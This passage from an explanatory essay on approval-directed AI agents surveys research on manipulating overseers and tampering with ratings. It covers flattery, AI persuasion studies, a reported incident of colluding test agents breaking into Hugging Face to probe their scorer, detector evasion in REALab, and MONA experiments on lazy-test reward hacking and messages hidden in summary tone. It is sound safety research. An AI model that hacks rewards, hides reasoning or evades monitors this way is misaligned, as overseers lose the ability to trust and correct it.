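The ratings are limited evidence because users chose whether to rate, each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply. The pattern could partly reflect the sort of people who seek personal advice from a chatbot and then rate it.

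Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite bad advice and generated 32 answers to each. Picking the highest-scoring answer produced disempowering answers about as often as picking at random. So a developer can apparently remove much of the bias in users' raw feedback, but this reward model still didn't reliably discourage the bad answers.

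### When the raters change

None of these experiments gave a model a way to choose its own rater, so there is no direct evidence that training on ratings teaches a model to replace its overseer. However, a popular chatbot's raters can become more approving on average without anyone planning it, because users who dislike the chatbot leave.

Suppose 50 users enjoy flattery and rate it 0.9, and another 50 dislike it and rate it 0.4, for an average of 0.65. If a flattering update drives away five of the first group and 25 of the second, the average among those who remain rises to about 0.72, although nobody has changed their rating. If the developer trains on the new ratings, the training data will favor flattery more than before.

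Some evidence supports parts of this story. Cheng and colleagues found that flattery made people more willing to return. Sharma and colleagues found that worrying patterns became more common in Claude's rated conversations during 2025, especially from around June. They list several possible explanations, including that new models changed who uses Claude and who leaves ratings, and that users became more comfortable discussing personal problems.

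### How persuasive current systems are

To win over a sceptical overseer, an agent might have to change their mind, and current AI systems are good at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The AI systems moved their ratings 8.2 points further than ordinary online workers did and 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing.

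Forty-three of the debaters returned for coaching, in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said in their place, but they still trailed by 4.1 points. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. A conversation with an AI system raised the average donation by about 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, while professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

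The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from how much information it can supply. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters.

False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants' sense of whether their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was false. An overseer who reads an agent's long report quickly could have the same trouble noticing false claims. A word limit would probably help, but even with one, the AI was about as persuasive as a well-prepared debater. That is still a lot of influence over someone who is supposed to judge independently.

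When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. One conversation therefore seems to be a poor way to change someone permanently. But an overseer might talk to the same agent every day for years, and nobody has tested the effect of that.

Hackenburg and colleagues told the AI systems to persuade people, so the experiments measure what the systems can do when asked rather than what training on ratings makes them do. The participants also had no duty to check what they read. A professional overseer who has access to the underlying records and a reason to be suspicious should do better.

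### Agents that studied their scorer

The strongest evidence of planning comes from a case in which the scorer wasn't a person. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

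Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. They looked for a way to pass anyway and soon found one, but they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check how they had done it. METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

The behaviour here is hard to explain as a habit that training had selected. The agents wrote about what the scorer might look for, ran experiments to find out, and divided the work among themselves over several days. Their written reasoning might be an unreliable guide to their motives, as in the experiments by Williams and colleagues, but their actions were consistent with it. The investigators had to rely heavily on AI systems to read about 1,300 transcripts, so some details may be wrong, but the overall pattern doesn't depend on any single transcript.

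Trying to control an automated scorer is an attempt to seize the rating channel, because the score doesn't come from an overseer's judgement. The agents also tried to make a forbidden solution look legitimate, much as Everitt and Hutter's agent might glue a picture in front of its camera. This would have counted as deception if a person had been doing the scoring. But Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. We don't know whether they would have studied a human rater as closely if their scores had depended on one.

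### What carries over to an approval-directed agent

Training changed the chatbots' habits after people had rated their answers, whereas Arthur, the approval-directed agent, predicts how Hugh, its overseer, would rate an action before taking it. The agents in the Hugging Face attack were trying to pass a test, regardless of whether anyone would have approved of their methods.

Of these results, those on deception apply most directly to approval-directed agents. Suppose Arthur has learned to predict the ratings Hugh would give if he had three minutes per answer. Hugh would give 0.5 to an admission that a passage doesn't settle the question and 0.7 to a polished wrong argument, so Arthur gives the wrong argument. It doesn't have to discover this strategy by trial and error, as Wen and colleagues' models did, because its predictions already include Hugh's mistake. Comparing more answers makes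 the problem worse, as with an over-optimized reward model.

If Arthur instead predicts what Hugh would say if he had plenty of time and all the facts, it should give the honest answer. Wen and colleagues' experiment with rewarding true correctness supports this. But they already had the right answers, which nobody has for most of the work people would want Arthur to do.

Arthur would also have an accurate model of its rater, Hugh, because its whole method depends on one. The simulated chatbot had only a short profile and a conversation from which to identify vulnerable users. If Hugh tends to approve spending requests late on Fridays, a good predictor will learn that. Arthur would then ask on Friday rather than Monday because Friday has the higher predicted rating, even if it has no wish to exploit the weakness.

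The experiment in which the chatbot talked users into harmful behaviour applies less well to Arthur. The chatbot gained because the users' later ratings went up, and Arthur counts only the rating for its present action. Farquhar and colleagues' MONA experiments tested a form of training with the same restriction. But Arthur's indifference to Hugh's mood also depends on ratings of actions it didn't take, and ChatGPT's users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down only to the answer they had just read.

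The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues make it easier to believe that ordinary text in a proposal could distort Hugh's judgement as he reads it. A long report with dozens of plausible claims might be enough, without the exotic mind-changing argument that Christiano's commenters imagined.

The Hugging Face attack bears on a different premise, that the agent can foresee how its actions would affect its rating. In 2014 this was a guess about future machines. Twelve years later, agents investigated how a program would score them and planned around what they expected it to check, so the general ability to reason about a scorer now exists. Nobody has shown that a model trained on human ratings makes similar plans about the people who rate it.

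## Judging each plan by the overseer as they are now

An agent that can reason about its scorer, as the agents in the Hugging Face attack did, may realize that a different scorer would be easier to satisfy. One remedy is to have only the current scorer judge plans, including any plan to change the scorer. In *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018), Abram Demski describes how this works when the scorer is a program, and he presents approval-direction as a similar step for a human scorer.

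### The easy and hard problems of wireheading

Demski's easy problem of wireheading concerns an agent that predicts the reward it will receive and takes whatever action makes this prediction highest. If a program U computes the reward, the agent looks for the action with the highest expected value of

U_later(what happens after the action),

where U_later is the program as it will stand by then. Editing the program to print a huge number is an excellent action for such an agent. An observation-utility agent instead looks for the highest expected value of

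U_now(what happens after the action).

The agent uses the current program to score each future it considers, so a future in which the program has been edited gets no credit for the score the edited version would give. Demski credits the idea to Daniel Dewey, who in 2011 credited Nick Hay.

The problem becomes hard when the program has to refer to a person. If U_now measures how pleased Hugh, the overseer, is with the result, the agent has no reason to edit the program, but it can still score well by making Hugh easier to please.

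Suppose Hugh manages a staff canteen and Arthur, his AI agent, is comparing two plans for the month. One is to improve the food, which would result in 20 complaints. The other is to leave the food alone, which would result in 100 complaints, and spend the month convincing Hugh that people who complain are cranks. Hugh's scoring program gives the canteen 100 points minus the number of complaints. If Arthur convinces him, Hugh will delete complaints from the formula, and the canteen will score 100 however many people complain.

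| What Arthur maximizes | Improve the food | Convince Hugh | Arthur's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score the program will show at the end of the month | 80 | 100 | Convince Hugh |
| Score that today's program gives the month | 80 | 0 | Improve the food |
| Hugh's satisfaction at the end of the month | 80 | 95 | Convince Hugh |
| Today's Hugh's rating of the plan | 80 | 5 | Improve the food |

Judging plans by today's program removes the incentive to get the formula changed. It doesn't remove the incentive to manipulate Hugh if the formula is "how satisfied is Hugh?", because today's version of that formula gives 95 to any month that ends with Hugh contented, however he got that way. If today's Hugh rates the plans himself, he gives "convince Hugh that people who complain are cranks" a 5, because he reads it before anyone has convinced him. Christiano's rule of asking Hugh before acting ruled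 out HACK in the same way.

Demski prefers this kind of change to punishing each method of tampering, because to punish them all, the designers would have to foresee every method while the agent kept getting more capable.

The designers still have to decide how long Arthur should keep using the judgement of "today's Hugh". If Arthur keeps a fixed copy of Hugh's judgement from January, it can't change the copy by manipulating Hugh in February, but Hugh can't correct the copy's mistakes either. If the designers refresh the copy every day, it will include Hugh's corrections but also the effects of slow persuasion. Hugh might then approve, one day at a time, a series of small steps that he would have rejected as a whole in January.

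### A model in place of the person

Demski raises two difficulties with approval-directed agents: how to trust a learned model of human evaluation, and how to compete with systems that plan ahead. Byrnes's *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* explains why the learned model is necessary. A person considers several plans a second. At two a second for 16 hours a day, that is about 42 million a year. Reviewing each plan for a minute would take about 350 people working full time, and useful AI systems would do many years' worth of such thinking. The plans might also exist only as patterns inside the system that no reviewer could read.

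So an overseer model, trained to predict Hugh's ratings, has to do nearly all the judging. Arthur then avoids the plan "convince Hugh that people who complain are cranks" only if the model predicts the low rating Hugh would give it.

Training the model on more of Hugh's ratings won't necessarily fix its mistakes. Demski gives the example of a system that learns from labelled examples what counts as building a bridge. The rule "whatever the people labelled as bridge-building in this training set" will always fit the labels at least as well as the idea of a bridge does. Adding examples of failed bridges can't rule it out, since that would require giving the same example two labels. Likewise, a model that copies Hugh's mistake about the payroll program fits his ratings better than one that captures his considered approval.

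Demski tentatively suggests having people judge the system's hypotheses as well as its examples. They could classify made-up cases, such as a bridge in an imaginary world where nobody is evaluating bridges. This would count as a bridge under the intended idea but not under the idea about labels. But the system would have to explain its hypotheses in terms people understand, which Demski considers a large problem in its own right.

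How much the model's errors matter depends on how its ratings are used. FAR AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) considers AI systems that help to train or check a main system. The main system is more likely to exploit a helper that supplies the signal it is trained to maximize than one whose output has little to do with its goal, such as a tool that inspects the main system's internal workings. An approval-directed agent's model of Hugh is the most exposed to exploitation, because the agent uses the model's ratings to choose every action.

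### Turner's case against searching for high grades

In 2022 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued, in work partly co-written with Garrett Baker, that designers should stop trying to build any agent that aims to find plans a grader scores highly. The grader can be a person, a program or a model of a person.

He imagines a mother who wants her son to work hard and behave well at school. She could make him care about working hard and behaving well, or she could make him care about doing what she would evaluate as hard work and good behaviour. In the second case, he consults his model of her and picks the plan it rates highest. At first, the boy behaves much the same either way. But suppose his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and, without noticing, rates plans higher when they involve the gym. The boy who wants high evaluations starts spending time there. Once he is far more intelligent,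 he studies his model of her and discovers that it gives a rating of 10 million, instead of the usual 8 or 9, to the plan of drawing strange scribbles on a blackboard with his head tilted at 63 degrees.

The boy judges his plans by the model of his mother that he has always had in his head. He hasn't deceived his real mother or changed her mind, so asking him to use her present judgement would change nothing. Turner's argument is therefore still a problem for approval-direction after Demski's step.

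The argument relies on the optimizer's curse, which is the tendency to overestimate the value of whichever option looks best. Suppose all the plans Arthur considers are really worth 0.5, and the model's ratings have random, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. On average, the highest-rated plan will be overrated by about 0.15 if he considers 10 plans, 0.32 if he considers 1,000, and 0.49 if he considers a million. The overestimate grows slowly with the number of plans, and a designer who knows its size can discount high ratings accordingly. Turner is more worried about errors like the 10 million, which nobody has measured and a wide enough search will find.

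He doesn't think a simpler task would help. A very intelligent agent that wants a high grade for planting flowers could look for plans that fool the grader, even though everyone knows what planting flowers means. He also objects that the design is wasteful, because one part tries to fool the grader while another tries to prevent that. He was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader that could withstand an agent of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader were somewhat smarter.

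Turner explicitly included approval-directed agents, but noted that they compare single actions, which are far fewer than long plans. Turner expects little trouble if Arthur can only choose among a handful of simple moves. But if one action can be three paragraphs of English, Turner expects a smart agent to find paragraphs that exploit the grader.

### Whether the alternative is safer

Turner had no objection to people grading an AI system during training, but he opposed building an agent that tries to get the grades. He wanted the trained agent to care about the task itself, like the boy who wants to work hard.

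Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, agreed that a search for high grades tends to find the grader's mistakes, but he denied that Turner's alternative avoids the problem, because somebody still has to give the agent its values. The mother might end up with a son who values challenging work, enrols in increasingly hard courses and gets increasingly bad grades. Or a trainer might mistake a picture of diamonds for real ones and reward the agent, which then learns to want pictures. In both cases, the human's error affects the agent during training rather than when it compares plans.

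Turner answered that values don't have to be perfect. People love their mothers without having an exact definition of love. An agent that cares about diamonds has no reason to search for things it would mistake for diamonds, whereas an agent that wants high grades has a reason to search for mistakes in the grading, and one badly overrated plan could cause a disaster. Shah agreed that values don't have to be perfect but thought wrong ones could still be disastrous. For example, an agent rewarded for thinking about "pretty, transparent rocks" might make diamonds during training and later cover the universe in quartz.

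Shah also thought a grader could be good enough without being flawless, especially if it is shown how the agent arrived at a plan. It would be hard to judge "synthesize this DNA sequence and release it in a pond" from those words alone, but a grader that is also shown why the agent chose the sequence can judge its purpose. Shah would want the grader to reject any plan that makes the agent much more intelligent without improving the grader to match. He proposed using a robust grader during training, not deliberately building an agent that wants high grades, though he thought the result would be acceptable even if training produced such an agent.

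They also disagreed about which agents the argument covers. Turner had sketched a program for an agent that values diamonds. The agent repeatedly changes a plan to increase the number of diamonds it predicts will result. Shah couldn't see why this wasn't a search for a high grade. Turner admitted he had no exact definition but thought the two kinds of agent would come up with different plans, because training an agent to get high grades teaches it to think of plans such as "study how the grader works", while training it to make diamonds teaches it to think about diamonds. Shah replied that the comparison then depends on how each agent was trained, which Turner's case had mostly left out.

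Other commenters doubted that designers could do without the search for the highest-rated plan. One said that planning might be too useful to abandon, so somebody would have to learn how to do it safely. Another worried that an agent without this search would lose out to a competitor that used it. Turner thought the opposite, because an agent that searches everywhere has to work to protect itself from the traps it finds. One defender of his approach eventually agreed that its advantage wasn't obvious, but still thought it more promising on balance.

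Shah came closest to a definition when he described an agent whose grader would approve of a search for ways to trick it. He thought he would need more detail to say whether an approval-directed agent fits. Hugh certainly wouldn't approve of such a search, so a decent model of him would reject the proposal "find a text that fools Hugh's model". But a wide search for the highest-rated text may find a text that fools the model anyway. Turner's argument is therefore strong against an Arthur that searches widely through complex actions, and much weaker against an Arthur that compares a few simple actions.

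### Raising the overseer along with the agent

Even a perfect copy of today's Hugh can't judge an idea he doesn't understand. In the 2022 AXRP podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler describes this as an inherent difficulty of overseeing powerful AI systems.

According to Byrnes, moving the judge inside the agent makes the limitation worse. Hugh can see from finished work whether the new material is strong or the machine runs. But if a model of Hugh has to approve each idea before Arthur explores it, Hugh's ignorance can end the research before it produces any results.

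Christiano proposes amplification, which gives Hugh copies of the agent as helpers so that his ability as overseer grows with the agent's. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* defines Amp(M) as a human answering a question with access to a model M. To judge whether a bridge design is safe, Hugh might ask one copy of M about the soil, another about the steel and a third about the wind, then combine their answers. Engineers train M to give the answer Hugh reached with its help, then repeat the process with the improved M.

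With unlimited training, the model would behave like an enormous tree of people consulting one another. If each person consults ten others and the tree has three levels below Hugh, one answer draws on 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 people. If each person thinks for an hour, together they do over half a year of full-time work. An overseer with this much help could investigate an unfamiliar idea in physics instead of rejecting it because he doesn't understand the words.

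An advantage of this arrangement is that the overseer is always at least as capable as what the new model is trained to copy, because engineers train each model to match Hugh assisted by an earlier model. However, *An overview of 11 proposals* warns that the new model can surpass what it copies by finding a more efficient way to produce the same answers, and that it must do so for the method to be practical to run. A deceptive model might also be able to hide from a more capable overseer, depending on the tools available for inspecting the model.

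Amplification also assumes that people can divide hard questions into easier ones. According to the same paper, it may fall short on problems that need a flash of insight, if a tree of people can't reproduce one. A thousand people who each work on a small part of a problem may all miss an idea that would occur only to someone thinking about the whole.

It is also unclear whether the overseer would improve fast enough at judging the plans that matter most. In another exchange, a critic argued that developers can't train supervising AI systems on the complicated and dangerous plans that planning systems will eventually propose, so the supervisors might misjudge them. Christiano asked why the planners would cope with unfamiliar plans if the supervisors couldn't. His challenge is fair if both kinds of system learn in the same way. However, Turner denies that equal ability is enough. Checking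 a plan is usually easier than inventing one, but he thinks this stops being true when the inventor knows how the checker works and designs the plan to fool it. FAR AI suggests that amplification might let designers steer the search away from inputs likely to fool a helper. If that worked, the supervisors would face fewer of the deceptive plans that worry Turner.

Demski has described a stranger problem that could affect an imagined overseer with AI helpers. Suppose an agent tries to do what an ideal society would decide, and works out that this society would build a copy of the agent to help it deliberate. If the copy could take control of the deliberations, the agent would have a reason to make the society's values easy to satisfy. The agent's standard would be open to manipulation even though it existed only in the agent's reasoning. Demski suggests that the agent ignore any effect its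 choices have on its estimate of the standard and count only their effects on the real world.

A commenter on Byrnes's post proposed a simpler approach, rewarding the agent for explanations that the simulated human understands well enough to repeat the experiments. The agent must have built any new concept out of older ones, so it may be able to explain the steps. If it can't, the concept may be nonsense, like the "torsion fields" of pseudoscience. The requirement to repeat the experiments is the valuable part, because rewarding a feeling of understanding would favour explanations that merely seem clear. Wen and colleagues' evaluators accepted many wrong answers of that kind.

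Byrnes rejects amplification and expects the systems it produces to be too weak to matter much in causing or preventing an AI catastrophe. Another objection in the comments was that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had probably solved an open mathematical problem, which made it harder to believe that such methods must stay weak. This is limited evidence for amplification, because nobody claimed that the model had been trained that way, and an expert can check a proof without trusting its author.

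### Pride and the imagined judge

In March 2026 Byrnes tried to separate approval-direction from amplification by pointing to something people already do. He imagines Alex, who takes pride in being honest and admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex would love to have Hugh's approval, and could probably get it by tricking Hugh into thinking he is honest. But when Alex considers the trick, he imagines Hugh knowing about the plan and being appalled. The plan feels bad to Alex straight away, which gives him a reason to drop it.

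This is the same arrangement as today's Hugh rating the plan in the canteen example. Byrnes proposes that it comes from "Approval Reward", an innate part of the brain's reward system that gives people a small burst of pleasure when they see themselves as the kind of person someone they admire would want them to be. The mechanism is a hypothesis, but people do sometimes keep to a principle when they are sure nobody will find out, or even when they expect the people they care about most to despise them for it. Someone whose only aim was to win future approval would have no reason to do that.

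Byrnes thinks the example makes approval-direction more credible because it shows that the arrangement is compatible with general intelligence. He doesn't claim that the desire for approval always outweighs Alex's other motives, and when it doesn't, Alex may still trick Hugh. The imagined Hugh also has only the opinions that Alex gives him, which may differ from the real Hugh's.

One commenter saw this as a serious weakness. If imagined approval drifts from what is good, no feedback corrects it. The real Hugh can object when Alex misjudges him, but someone who imagines the approval of a fictional character or a dead hero will never hear an objection. The commenter also thought people might behave well partly because their abilities are limited. If designers limited an AI system's intelligence to keep it safe, someone else could copy the design and remove the limit.

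Another commenter suggested that honesty might depend more on the consequences of getting caught, since Hugh would become an enemy if he discovered the trick. If so, an agent powerful enough not to fear Hugh might lose much of its reason to be honest. That commenter also suspected that people seek approval from the whole group they identify with. A large group of AI agents might come to value one another's approval instead of people's, and their values could drift together.

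Alex can also argue with the Hugh he imagines. He might decide that he is only sparing Hugh an unnecessary worry, and the imagined Hugh might accept the excuse. A clever person can often describe a bad plan in a way that doesn't trouble their conscience. In Turner's terms, Alex has found a mistake in his grader, and an agent that considered many more descriptions would find more mistakes.

Byrnes says he doesn't know whether the human example can solve either of Demski's difficulties. When a commenter asked whether imagined approval was a promising approach for AI, he replied that his post contained no plan for aligning AI and that he had none. He compared his interest in pride to the Wright brothers' interest in soaring birds, which taught them a lot about flight even though their plane didn't look like a bird.

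## Small actions, short horizons and decoupled feedback

Alex's pride keeps him honest only while it outweighs what he would gain by tricking Hugh. Designers can also remove that gain by arranging an agent's choices or training so that the agent gains nothing from influencing a later rating.

Christiano's two main measures of this kind were to make each of Arthur's actions too small to contain a takeover and to have Hugh rate each action as if it hadn't happened. Small actions help because Arthur gets no credit today for distorting a rating next week.

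The number of available actions matters as well as their size. If an agent can only press one of 50 buttons, Hugh could check every button in an afternoon. But an agent that writes three-word messages from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has a trillion possible messages, which is too many for Hugh to check.

Rating actions beforehand is slow. A robot that makes ten decisions a second can't wait for Hugh to read a description of each one. Arthur avoids the delay by predicting Hugh's ratings, but engineers need real ratings to train the predictor, and they may have to collect them after the agent has influenced Hugh.

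### Rating one action while taking another

The DeepMind paper *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* describes decoupled approval, a training method that gets much of the benefit of rating actions beforehand without making the agent wait. At each step, the agent independently draws two actions from its current policy. It carries out one, a, and asks the overseer to rate the other, k, called the query.

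Suppose an agent's policy is to do honest work 90% of the time and press a certain button 10% of the time. In 9% of steps it works and asks the overseer about pressing, and in another 9% it presses and asks about working. It presses the button and asks about pressing in only 1% of steps. In ordinary training, the overseer always rates pressing after the agent has pressed the button, when pressing may already have affected the overseer.

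After each rating, the training changes the policy by the rule

θ_new = θ + α · d · ∇ log π(k),

where θ stands for the numbers that define the policy, α sets how large each change is, and d is the rating that arrives, distorted or not. The last term, ∇ log π(k), is the direction of change that makes the query more likely. A high rating therefore makes the agent more likely to choose the action it asked about. The action it carried out enters the rule only through its effect on d.

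Suppose the action adds some amount c to whatever rating arrives. Because the agent draws a and k independently, the average contribution of c to the update is

(average of c) × (average of ∇ log π(k)).

The second average is always zero because the probabilities of the actions must add up to 1, so they can't all rise at once. A uniform shift in the ratings therefore cancels out, however large it is.

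Suppose honest work is worth 1 and pressing the button is worth 0, but pressing adds 5 to every rating. Ordinary training gives 1 for work and 0 + 5 = 5 for pressing, so the agent learns to press. With decoupled approval, if the agent presses with probability p, the average ratings are:

Work: 1 + 5p

Pressing: 0 + 5p

Work is ahead by 1 for every value of p, so the agent learns to work. For the same reason, Arthur had no incentive to choose an action merely because it raised all of Hugh's ratings by 0.2.

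### When the shift is not uniform

Now suppose the extra 5 applies only to ratings of pressing, as it might if the agent's action persuaded Hugh that pressing the button was a fine thing to do. The averages become:

Work: 1

Pressing: 5p

Training favors pressing when p is above 0.2. If the agent starts by pressing 30% of the time, pressing has an average rating of 1.5, so training makes it more common, which raises its average further, until the agent presses almost every time. If the agent starts at 10%, the average is 0.5 and training eliminates pressing. Christiano's HACK example has the same self-fulfilling pattern.

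The DeepMind researchers call these actions "self-aggrandizing". They accept that their proof doesn't cover such actions and that the assumption of a uniform shift is too strong for many real settings. They suspect that the method would still usually work if the agent were unlikely enough to choose such an action at each step. The agent that starts at 10% is some evidence for this. But more effective persuasion lowers the threshold. If persuading Hugh added 100 instead of 5, pressing would be favored at any probability above 1%. Training is also partly random, so an agent could cross the threshold if it happened to press and ask about pressing in a few early steps.

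Much of what people would call manipulation is self-aggrandizing. A joke that puts Hugh in a good mood may raise all his ratings, but a misleading summary of a payroll program raises the rating of that program, and propaganda for gardens raises the ratings of gardens. The paper's opening example falls partly outside its proof. In that example, a personal assistant changes its user's preferences to make them easier to satisfy, either by making the user rate everything highly or by giving the user preferences that follow simple rules. If the user adds the same amount to every rating, the change cancels out. If the user now wants different things, the order of the ratings has changed and the guarantee no longer applies.

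As in the HACK example, the agent has no reason to turn Hugh into someone who gives every action the highest rating, although if he did rate that way, the agent couldn't learn anything from his ratings.

Decoupling also does nothing about proposals that mislead Hugh as he reads them, because he still has to read the query.

### Apples and movable scores

The researchers tested decoupled approval in REALab, a simulated 3D world in which the agent's feedback is stored in objects it can touch. The distance between two blocks on the floor represents the score, so an agent that pushes a block changes its own score. In the main task, small apples are worth 1 each. Standing on a sensor opens a door to a large apple, which is worth 10 and ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small apples first.

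The approval given to these agents came from a program, not a person. The program had learned the task with scores it couldn't alter, and it wasn't designed to penalize tampering. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the score the agent received ever differed from the correct one by more than 10.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
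| Q-learning, approval of the action taken | 26% | 9.5 |
| Q-learning, decoupled approval | 12% | 11.9 |
| Policy gradient, approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Policy gradient, decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure scores the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Policy gradient is the update rule above, while Q-learning keeps a running estimate of how good each action is. An agent with nothing to gain from disturbing the blocks still disturbs them roughly 6% of the time, so the 6% in the last row means policy gradient with decoupled approval did as well as anyone could expect.

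Even without decoupling, agents that considered only the approval for their latest action tampered far less than the ordinary agent. They collected apples until they happened to come across the blocks, then threw one to get a high score. They didn't go looking for the blocks, because a later opportunity to tamper was worth nothing to them. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering, and agents trained with it generally walked past the blocks.

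Punishing tampering worked much worse. The researchers trained a detector that caught every tampering episode in a test on a separate agent, then used it to penalize an ordinary agent during training. After training, that agent tampered in 84% of episodes. It had learned to spin between the two blocks and move each a little at a time, which got past the detector in 46% of episodes. This supports Demski's preference for removing the incentive to tamper over punishing each method of tampering.

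The REALab results are better than the proof guarantees, because pushing blocks doesn't shift all ratings equally. But pushing a block takes control of the rating channel without persuading anyone. The agents also trained for roughly 100 million steps, far more than people could rate.

With human raters, decoupling may make accurate ratings harder to give. Suppose Hugh watches a robot carry a box across a room while it asks him how good it would have been to open the window. He can see what happened to the box, but he has to imagine what would have happened if the robot had opened the window. The proof assumes he rates the imagined action correctly. It also doesn't cover situations unlike those in training, where a trained agent might find ways to tamper that the training had blocked.

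### MONA

Much of the improvement in REALab had come from approval with a short horizon. Farquhar and colleagues made this the basis of MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), which they intended to help even if the overseer couldn't tell that an agent was misbehaving. "Myopic" means that each action is reinforced only according to its own reward.

In each situation s, MONA looks for the action a with the highest value of

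r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. A MONA agent can still learn to do things that pay off much later, but only if the overseer expects them to pay off. As Farquhar and colleagues put it in a blog post, its long-term plans should follow strategies that people can predict.

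An agent has a "control incentive" over something if it could get a higher score by controlling it directly. According to Theorem 3.1 of the paper, an ordinary agent choosing an action has a control incentive over every state of the world and every reward from that point until the end of the task, but a MONA agent has one only over the immediate state, the immediate reward and the overseer's approval of that action.

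The proof uses a diagram whose arrows show what affects what. An action affects the state of the world, which affects the next state, and so on to each later reward. All those rewards count for the ordinary agent. The MONA agent's actions also affect later rewards, but those rewards don't count, and no arrow leads from them back to the approval of the present action. Leaving out that arrow is an assumption about how the overseer works, so the theorem doesn't apply if the overseer waits to see what happens before giving approval.

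### Three experiments

In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. The program's score depended on how many of those tests it passed.

Suppose the problem is to say whether a triangle has two equal sides. If all ten tests use triangles that do, every test is correct, and a program that always answers "True" passes them all. Lazy tests like these and thorough tests might both earn a reward of 0.1 in the first step. If the model's program would pass all ten lazy tests but only six of ten thorough ones, the total rewards are 1.1 and 0.7, so ordinary training favours the lazy tests. Under MONA, both sets of tests are compared on the first step's 0.1 alone, so training doesn't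 favour the lazy ones.

Over ten training runs with each method, ordinary training produced simple tests and programs that exploited them. It scored higher than MONA during training, but its programs did worse on a separate set of good tests. The model found this trick while exploring under both methods, but only ordinary training reinforced it. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer to leave room for training to improve it, which makes the experiment less like normal use.

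The second experiment concerned hidden messages. A model had to summarize a made-up loan application without mentioning one of the applicant's personal characteristics, then accept or reject the application based only on its summary. A monitor penalized any mention of the characteristic. The researchers built the data so that the characteristic always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's finances did so only 70% of the time.

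With ordinary training, the model learned to pass the forbidden information through the tone of its summary. It described the same finances favourably for one applicant and sceptically for another, then used the tone to decide. The monitor almost never detected this. Changing the characteristic while keeping the rest of the application and the right answer the same sharply reduced the model's performance. The same change didn't affect the MONA model's performance, which was about as high as possible without using the characteristic.

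The researchers once accidentally ran this experiment with the monitor's penalty reversed, so the model earned a reward for mentioning the characteristic. It still hid the information in its tone. They suspect that earlier safety training had made the model reluctant to mention the characteristic openly, so conveying it through tone was easier to learn. If so, a model may learn to hide its reasons even when stating them isn't penalized.

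The third experiment used the board with the camera and the blocks, where ordinary agents cover the camera and score twice. The researchers varied how many steps ahead the training looked. With a horizon of one step and accurate approval, the agent pushed a single block into the hole, as intended. With longer horizons, it learned to cover the camera. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the one-step agent did the task less reliably. A slightly longer horizon restored its performance without leading it to cover the camera, so designers might be able to trade some safety for ability. Training with MONA also stopped the behavior in an agent that had already learned to block the camera.

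### When approval depends on what happened

One natural approach is to let an overseer see how an action turns out before rating it. Farquhar and colleagues tried an automated version of this in the loan experiment. After the model wrote a summary, a frozen copy of the model made the loan decision, and the quality of that decision became the approval for the summary. Because the copy was frozen, the two models couldn't learn to cooperate, and the model was still trained to optimize only one step ahead.

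The hidden messages still came back when the model learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen copy to the right decision. The copy used the forbidden information though no one had trained it to. To avoid this, approval has to depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on what it achieves.

Better forecasters can cause the same problem. If an overseer bases approval on a prediction market, where traders bet on the result, some traders may notice the hidden signal in the summary and correctly predict a good score. The overseer would then reward the trick without understanding it.

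In the payroll example, Hugh would have caught the misleading summary if he had waited to rate it until the part-time staff complained. Other researchers have proposed a similar way to reduce sycophancy, in which raters see the simulated results of an answer. But once results affect the rating, Arthur gains by influencing which results Hugh sees, for example by persuading the staff not to complain. Rating in advance avoids rewarding these longer plans to mislead Hugh, but he can still be misled about the present proposal. Farquhar and colleagues think rating in advance will be safer for very capable systems, if other methods can deal with the misleading proposals.

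### What can still happen in one step

Farquhar and colleagues concede that MONA doesn't remove the agent's incentive to mislead the overseer about the current action. This follows from Theorem 3.1, since approval of the current action is one of the things the agent has an incentive to control.

In the second step of the programming experiment, the model could have used such a trick by writing a program that recognized each expected test and printed the stored answer. MONA would have reinforced this because it takes only one action.

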